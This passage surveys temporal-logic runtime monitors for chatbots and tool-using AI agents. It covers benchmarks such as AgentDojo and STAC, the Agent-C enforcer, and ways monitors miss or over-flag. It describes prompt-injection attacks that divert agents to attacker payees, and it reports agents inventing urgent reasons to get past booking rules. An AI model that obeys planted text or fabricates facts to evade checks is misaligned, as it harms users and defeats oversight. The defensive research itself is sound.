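Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by banning propositions that amount to a verdict. Each proposition must describe something observable in the conversation so far, help distinguish similar conversations that differ in safety, and be usable in several rules. They split "harmful help" into smaller facts, such as whether the user asked for a method, whether the reply gave one, and whether it refused. They also checked that adding a banned proposition to the labels never changed the verdict.

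This makes disagreements easier to locate, because a reviewer can accept that the reply contained a procedure but dispute that the user's aim was harmful. However, "harmful aim" and "effective refusal" are still judgments, though smaller ones. Alamdari and colleagues give a similar example, in which a chatbot must "warmly greet the customer" before continuing. The formula can check that the greeting came first, but whether it counts as warm depends on the labelling function. They warn of a "Formalism Trap", in which a formula fails to capture the full social concept it is supposed to represent.

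Labels can also hide arithmetic. TemporalGuard, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) attributes to Cohen and colleagues, also turns chat messages into propositions and checks them with past operators. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that such a logic can't directly express a limit on the rate of false positives over a rolling window, because it has no numbers to add up. A rule writer could add the proposition "the rate is too high", but someone reading only the formula couldn't check the window, the count or the threshold, because all three would be defined outside it.

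### Translating rules into logic

Most rules start as ordinary sentences, and few of the people who write them know temporal logic. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, tested whether language models can do the translation. They gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on 83 percent of first attempts and GPT 5-mini on 63 percent. With five attempts, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87 to 93 percent of the requirements, but someone would still have to identify the correct one.

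The hardest requirement was short. It allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17 percent of the translations were correct. A typical wrong formula was

```
always ((automatic mode AND NOT condition 1 AND NOT condition 2)
        → next (override allowed))
```

This formula requires the system to allow the override when neither condition holds, but doesn't forbid the override when either does. When condition 1 holds, the left side is false, so the formula is true whatever the system does. In the study, 23 formulas could be true even when the system had broken the requirement. The models also often combined several conditions, or even logical relations, into one proposition.

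Small words cause errors too. In tests on 112 aerospace requirements, *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) found that GPT-4o treated an "unless" as "not" and so dropped the requirement that something continue until a condition occurs.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher error rates than Newcomb and Ochoa found. Given 20 examples, GPT-5.2 was wrong on 48 percent of instructions for a logic with time intervals, and on 50 to 65 percent for Linear Temporal Logic, depending on difficulty. A much smaller model trained for the task was wrong on about 2 percent. Scoring may explain part of the difference between the two papers, since Newcomb and Ochoa accepted any formula that captured the meaning, while Wang and colleagues required one equivalent to the benchmark's answer. That benchmark contains 114 instructions with conflicting answers, so some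 of the errors reflect ambiguous English.

One example in the benchmark has the form "if A, then B, and this must always hold for the first 3 to 12 minutes". This could mean that B must accompany A whenever A occurs between minutes 3 and 12. In the benchmark's answer, however, whenever A occurs, B must hold from 3 to 12 minutes later. A compliance officer who wrote this rule might not notice the second reading until a monitor enforced it.

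Wang and colleagues propose that a translator should sometimes decline to answer. Their system translates each formula back into English, compares the result with the original instruction, and checks whether five separate translations agree. Agreement alone is weak evidence, since 37.5 percent of the translations that agreed were wrong. With both checks and a 10 percent limit on errors, the system accepted 35 percent of the instructions with time intervals and none of the instructions for Linear Temporal Logic. The limit applies to all instructions, including declined ones, so up to 29 percent of the accepted formulas could be wrong.

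A translation error affects every conversation the monitor evaluates, but a company translates each rule only once, so it can check the result carefully. It can run the formula on a few short conversations with known answers, without having to read the formula itself. For the shipping rule, three finished conversations would expose the mistakes discussed so far: one in which a customer pays and receives the order, one in which a customer receives it without paying, and one in which a visitor asks about sizes and leaves.

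## Rules over an AI agent's tool calls

Labelling is easier when an AI system acts through software instead of prose. An *AI agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by running other programs, called tools. Each use of a tool is a *tool call*, such as `delete_file(id=27)`, with a name, arguments and a place in the order of events. A monitor can identify this call as an attempt to delete file 27 without interpreting a sentence. It also receives the call before the tool runs, so it can block the deletion.

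Some rules need only the call itself. To enforce "no transfer above $1,000", a monitor reads the amount. The rule "no deletion without earlier approval of that object" depends on the past:

`always (delete(x) → once approved(x))`

The summary state is the set of approved objects. Sometimes a database already stores the relevant history, as when a booking record shows whether a passenger has taken the first flight of a trip. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) use only the proposed call and the current contents of the database, so they need no separate history. But a database of files usually doesn't record whether the user agreed to a deletion.

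### Five obligations for risky actions

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested history rules on recorded agent runs. It used MonPoly, the monitor that checked the 31-day withdrawal limit, with rules written in the same logic. No agent ran during the tests, so the results show what a monitor would have flagged, but not how an agent would have reacted to a refusal.

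Most of the runs came from two public collections, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo contains simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. In some runs, text planted in an email or another document is meant to divert the agent from the user's task, and AgentDojo records whether it does. STAC contains 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful one.

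The researchers wrote five general obligations. Each requires an approval at some point before a risky action:

| Type of action | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or canceling something | Delete, cancel, purge |
| Removing a protection | Disable, unlock |
| Committing money | Transfer, pay |
| Sending data out | Send, share, upload |
| Operating or configuring a device | Set, execute, adjust |

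The first obligation has the same form as the deletion rule above, with □ for "always" and ◆ for "once":

```
□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))
```

Chain 395 in STAC has four calls: `search_db`, `read`, `confirm_for_deletion` and `delete`. The labelling function gives no label to the first two because they only read data. It maps the other two to approval(395) and destructive(395), in that order, so the monitor raises no alarm. In chain 0 the only labelled event is export(0), with no approval before it, so the monitor raises an alarm.

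The rule does not flag chain 395, which is a miss because STAC contains only attacks. The labelling function counts `confirm_for_deletion` as an approval because of its name, although the agent made that call itself. The variable `a` also stands for the whole chain here rather than a particular file, so approval of one deletion would count as approval of every later risky action in the chain, including a payment.

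A program that searches tool names for keywords can misclassify even clearly named tools. The list of approval words at first included "ack", short for "acknowledge", but "ack" also occurs in `invite_user_to_slack`. Inviting someone to a chat group so counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. After the researchers corrected this and a few similar errors, detection in AgentDojo rose from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

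### What the monitor flagged

The monitor flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains, or 71.8 percent. MonPoly, VeriMon and DejaVu all flagged exactly the same chains, so a bug in one monitor is an unlikely explanation for the result. In AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues examined runs by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model:

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
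| Messaging (Slack) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

A banking agent makes payments whether it is working for its user or for an attacker, so a rule triggered by payments flags nearly every attack but also most legitimate work. The travel tasks involve few payments or messages, so the monitor flags few attacks and little legitimate work there. Across all tasks, the share of benign runs flagged is based on only 123 runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 22 to 38 percent. Even the lower end is too high for automatic blocking, and the researchers recommend using these rules only to choose which runs a person should review.

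The first alarm came before the harmful call in 52.4 percent of successful AgentDojo attacks and at that call in 17.7 percent. The other 29.9 percent raised no alarm. When the alarm came before the harmful call, the median lead was one call.

Those early alarms may be less useful than they appear. If an agent sends a routine email for its user and later makes a payment for an attacker, the alarm goes off at the email, but blocking the email wouldn't necessarily stop the payment. A grooming detector that warns at a harmless message has the same weakness.

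### Why the history rules lost their history

None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo contains an explicit approval. If approved(a) is never true, "once approved(a)" is always false, and the deletion rule simplifies:

1. always (destructive(a) → false)
2. always (not destructive(a))

The rule no longer depends on the past, so a program that kept no history and only searched tool names for words like "delete" would give the same verdicts. The logic can distinguish an approved deletion from an unapproved one, but the recorded runs contain only one of the two kinds.

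A better labelling function couldn't recover the approvals, because nobody had a chance to give them. Each AgentDojo run has exactly one message from the user, which states the task. An approval answers a proposal, so it needs a later message. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which the agent's instructions require it to ask before changing anything:

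| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of user messages per run | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the harmful or state-changing call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

Agent logs can contain approvals if the user takes part in the work. However, τ-bench has no attack labels, so the researchers couldn't use it to measure detection. They suggest combining its style of conversation with AgentDojo's attack labels.

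None of the attack collections records real times either, only the order of calls, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test rules with deadlines. One such rule allows an agent to export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. With consent at hour 0, MonPoly accepted an export at hour 12 and reported one at hour 48 as a violation. After new consent at hour 50, it accepted another at hour 60. These results confirm that the logic can express the rule, but they don't measure how common such violations are.

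Other harm does not show up in the sequence of calls. On R-Judge, a third collection, the obligations flagged 23.6 percent of unsafe records and 16.3 percent of safe ones. Most of its unsafe cases involve what the agent wrote, such as bad advice or private information.

### Rules about a particular payee

Two AgentDojo runs can contain the same three calls: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In the other, it goes to an account number found only in the text of an email. To identify the attack, a rule needs the results of the earlier calls as well as the payment call.

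Kekatos and colleagues therefore replaced the general rule on payments with one about the payee, where p is the account that receives the money:

```
□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p))
```

A similar rule for email requires the recipient to have appeared earlier as a contact. The next table compares each specific rule with the general obligation it replaces. The benign rates for the general rules are lower than in the previous table because each row measures one obligation, not all five:

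| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment without approval (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Payment to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any message or export without approval (office) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient (office) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The specific banking rule removed nearly half of the general rule's unnecessary alarms and lost about a ninth of its detections. The share of benign banking runs with an alarm fell from 44 to 24 percent, but there were only 25 such runs, so the drop was from 11 runs to 6. A larger comparison across many models supports this result. In 700 benign banking runs, the specific rule removed 75 alarms, and it couldn't have added any because it reacts only to payments that the general rule also flags.

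These rules still can't distinguish an attacker from a new landlord, because neither has an earlier payment on record. Kekatos and colleagues propose that payments to a new payee should require the user's explicit confirmation, which must name the exact payee and amount.

Any rule about the past also depends on the log being true, and an agent's log can include text that outsiders wrote. To address this, Kekatos and colleagues tested a stricter definition of a known payee, which requires the account number to have come from a lookup that the agent itself made. This didn't change the detection rate or the number of benign runs flagged, but it assumes that the account system gives correct answers.

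### What the log should record

Kekatos and colleagues propose that an agent's log should have twelve fields for every event. Grouped by their use in a rule, they are:

| Fields | What a rule can use them for |
|---|---|
| Tool, action | Recognizing the type of action |
| Object, recipient | Matching an approval to one file or payee |
| Actor, source, trust domain | Checking who acted and where a value came from |
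| Approval ID | Linking an action to the approval that allowed it |
| Timestamp, session ID | Applying deadlines and separating one session from another |
| State before, state after | Checking what the action changed |

The software that runs the agent has this information at the time of each call, so recording it adds little overhead. The attack collections include the tool and action and, in some runs, the object or recipient, but they lack most of the rest. Adding an approval field to AgentDojo wouldn't help, because the field would stay empty until the user had a chance to answer.

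Even a complete log does not determine how long an approval lasts. Under the formula with "once", approving the deletion of a file allows the agent to delete every later file with the same name. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, built a system that instead lets each approval cover only one call. When they applied its rules to recorded runs that had completed their tasks, one rule would have blocked five of the six calls to a tool, mainly because earlier calls had used up the confirmation. If a payment fails for a technical reason, a user may reasonably expect the agent to retry it without asking again.

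### Agent-C permits only compliant calls

In a live run, the monitor's refusal becomes part of the history, and the agent can respond to it. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which checks every tool call before it runs. One of its rules for an online shop requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order. In simplified form:

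```
Before(get_order_details(order),
       find_user_id_by_email(email),
       the lookup succeeded AND it returned the order's owner)
```

The last line matters because a customer who has proved their identity still shouldn't receive somebody else's order. `After` requires a later call, such as closing a file after opening it. `Seq` requires two calls to occur in order, `Forall` restricts every call to a tool, and `Exists` requires at least one call.

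When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the history and translates the history and rules into logical constraints. A *solver*, a program that checks whether constraints can all be true together, then looks for a continuation that would satisfy the rules. If it finds one, Agent-C permits the call. If not, the model must propose another. Agent-C can go back and regenerate only the faulty call if it has access to the model's internal probabilities; otherwise, it has to send the whole prompt again.

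A history is compliant in this system if at least one continuation satisfies the rules. In the terms used for unfinished histories, the verdict is "satisfied" or "undecided", but not "violated". The soundness theorem is

(τ is compliant and Agent-C returns the call c) ⇒ τ followed by c is compliant

where τ is the history so far. The proof follows from the design, because Agent-C returns a call only after the solver has found a compliant continuation. Kamath and colleagues then extend this result to whole runs:

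1. The empty history is compliant, provided the rules don't contradict each other.
2. Each permitted call keeps the history compliant.
3. The tool's output, which arrives afterward, must not make the history noncompliant.
4. By induction, every run that ends normally is compliant at each step.

The third step is why the rules can refer only to past outputs. Suppose a rule forbids any search that returns another customer's address. When Agent-C checks the search, the result doesn't exist yet. If Agent-C permits the search and such an address comes back, the violation has already happened. In Basin and colleagues' theory of enforcement, the call is controllable but its output is only observable.

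A `Before` rule avoids this problem because it uses an old output to judge a new call. If a customer lookup fails, the agent can't open an order yet, but it hasn't broken the rule on orders. Agent-C can also read the database before a call to find out who owns an order. It applies the same restriction to negated `Before` rules, rejecting those that mention outputs, because negation can turn a requirement about the past into one about the future.

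The theorem doesn't cover a run that ends with a duty unfulfilled, such as closing an open file. Agent-C marks that ending as an error, but it can't make the model close the file. The theorem also assumes that no other program changes the database between the check and the call.

### Compliance and task success in Agent-C

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, with a language model playing the customer. They measured *conformance*, the share of runs that followed the policy, and *utility*, the share that followed the policy and also completed the task. AgentSpec, one of the systems they compared it with, applies rules that developers attach to particular events. The figures are percentages:

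| Model and tasks | Protection | Conformance | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | None | 37.7 | 25.5 |
| | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 |
| | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | None | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| | AgentSpec | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| | Agent-C | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | None | 93.0 | 76.5 |
| | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | None | 70.0 | 42.0 |
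| | Agent-C | 100 | 43.5 |

The theorem predicts the perfect conformance, so the utility figures are more informative. Utility was higher than the unprotected agent's in all four comparisons. Part of this gain comes from how utility is defined, since a run that completes the task but breaks a rule counts as having no utility. An agent that can try again after a refused call can turn such a run into a success.

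On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B with Agent-C followed the rules in every run but failed the task in nearly two thirds of them. With AgentSpec, it broke the rules in about a fifth of runs, yet completed slightly more tasks without breaking them. An agent that made no calls at all would also comply perfectly with any rule that only restricts calls.

The researchers also wrote 17 retail and 17 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden retail requests in 29.4 percent of runs without protection and in none with Agent-C. On ordinary tasks, the checks lengthened the average run with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

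### One language for scoring, blocking and training

Agent-C's verdict is yes or no. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, also give partial credit, so that they can use the same rules to measure, enforce and train. Each rule has a weight, and the score for a run is

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Before each call, the system checks the rules it can decide from the history so far. It checks the others, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation", when the run ends. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) also use one checker both during and after the run in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. They prove that the two checks find the same violations if the rule is a safety property and the assumptions about the agent's environment hold.

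Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on 12 kinds of artificial procedure, with 360 runs per model in each setting. The tools performed simple arithmetic, so an agent needed no knowledge of the world, but it had to make from 2 to 50 calls in the right order. They compared no enforcement with two kinds of blocking:

- **Block and warn:** the system refuses a forbidden call and explains why, but permits it if the agent repeats it unchanged.
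- **Soft block:** the system ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Score, no enforcement | Score, block and warn | Score, soft block | Correct answers, no enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% |
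| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% |

Warnings improved the score of five models, but they raised the share of correct answers by only about two percentage points on average. Ending the run early lowered the score of three models. An agent that has made a mistake can often recover if it gets an explanation and another try.

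DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right answer without following the procedure, while Qwen3-Next-80B followed the procedure better but gave the wrong answer more than half the time. A company would prefer the first model if it checked only the answers and the second if it checked only the procedure. Which failure is worse depends on why the procedure exists. The order of the steps in arithmetic may not matter if the result is right, but an agent that recommends a suitable drug without checking for allergies is right only by luck.

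An agent can also get a high score despite a serious violation. If the allergy check has a weight of 1 out of a total of 40, an agent that skips only this check scores 0.975. The designer chooses the weights, but whatever they are, a high average does not guarantee that the agent followed every rule.

Partial credit helps in training because a model that goes from ten mistakes to five gets a better reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with a reward that was half compliance score, one quarter correctness and one quarter similarity to an ideal run. On the full benchmark, its compliance score rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and its correct answers from 13.4 to 57.2 percent, while its average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. On two kinds of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7 to 46.2 percent. Because the reward also counted correct answers, the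 experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rewarding compliance. The trained model still broke rules that made up more than a fifth of the total weight, so it would still need a monitor wherever a violation is unacceptable.

### Learning rules from labeled runs

Somebody has to write the rules for all of these systems. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also starts with an expert's rule, but then improves it using runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe. The program collects the runs that the current rule gets wrong, looks for facts that separate missed dangers from false alarms, tries several edits and keeps the best.

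In one example, the first rule flags every network call. It wrongly flags nine scripts that only download software packages, so the program adds an exception for them. The rule also misses a script that reads login details and contacts an outside computer by another method, so the program adds a condition for that combination.

The researchers used 191 runs of agents that execute code and 100 runs of simulated household robots:

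| | False alarms | Missed unsafe runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert's rule | 31 | 1 | 0.698 |
| Code, learned rule | 2 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Household, expert's rule | 0 | 35 | 0.493 |
| Household, learned rule | 4 | 3 | 0.933 |

The household counts cover all 52 unsafe runs in the collection, so they probably include runs that the program learned from. A separate test is a better guide to future performance. In that test, the program learned from 70 percent of the tasks and applied the rules to the rest, and F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for the household robots.

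The learned rules aren't yet full history rules. People label whole runs, but each rule checks one event at a time and flags the run if any event matches. The program can't learn "no network call after reading login details" unless someone has already put the relevant history into one of the facts it uses. Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators to future work. The code runs averaged only 1.4 events, so they contained little history to learn from.

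The experiments also don't measure task success. A false alarm suggests that a rule would have interrupted legitimate work, but nobody ran the agents with the learned rules to find out whether they could complete the task another way.

### When every permitted step fails the task

Agent-C guarantees that some continuation obeys the rules, but there may be no such continuation that also completes the user's task. In one τ-bench task, a customer demands a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop's policy allows refunds only to the original credit card or a gift card. The customer's request should fail in this case. Agent-C blocked the refund, and the agent passed the case to a person.

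In other cases, the rule is wrong. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written policies into rules, and "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could proceed. Every history under this rule is compliant, so the rule would score perfectly on a test of compliance alone. Their compiler now checks for such loops before a rule takes effect. It repaired or rejected 37 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13 percent of the retail rules for structural defects.

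With the remaining rules in force, the share of state-changing airline calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 percent (234 of 353) to 2.6 percent (3 of 116). The number of compliant calls fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. But in the AgentDojo banking tasks without an attack, task success fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent. One task asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill. The rule on known payees blocks this payment, although the user asked for it.

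Refusing one call early in a task can also block everything that depends on that call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports that, in tests of another system, the monitor blocked a medical agent from registering patients, and most of the agent's later calls failed because the patients didn't exist. Counting refused calls would make this one missing permission look like many separate problems.

Sometimes a permitted route exists, but the agent doesn't find it. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, point out that an agent may keep trying blocked calls if nobody tells it what to do instead. Their system therefore names a useful next step. In their example, an agent has to book a business trip under these rules:

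- It must check the distance before booking.
- It may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometers.
- It may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

If the agent tries to book before checking the distance, the system blocks the call and advises it to check. The system works out in advance which calls would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. It also treats the booking as an obligation and refuses the agent's "done" call until the booking succeeds. This lets it act on a liveness property, which a monitor that only halts programs can't do.

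However, refusing "done" can create a new dead end. Suppose the train and all economy seats are sold out, and the trip isn't urgent. The rules then forbid every remaining booking and also forbid the agent to finish without one. The agent can proceed only by claiming that the trip is urgent, and Anand and colleagues observed agents inventing urgent reasons to book business class. Yu and colleagues' system guards against invented facts by accepting facts only from tool results and the user's messages. The travel rules would also need another permitted ending, such as reporting that no compliant booking exists.

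The timing of a refusal also matters. If an agent has canceled a customer's old flight and the monitor then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping in the middle of a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state, and that the right response may be to undo earlier steps or call in a person. It would be safer to check that the new booking is available and permitted before canceling the old one.
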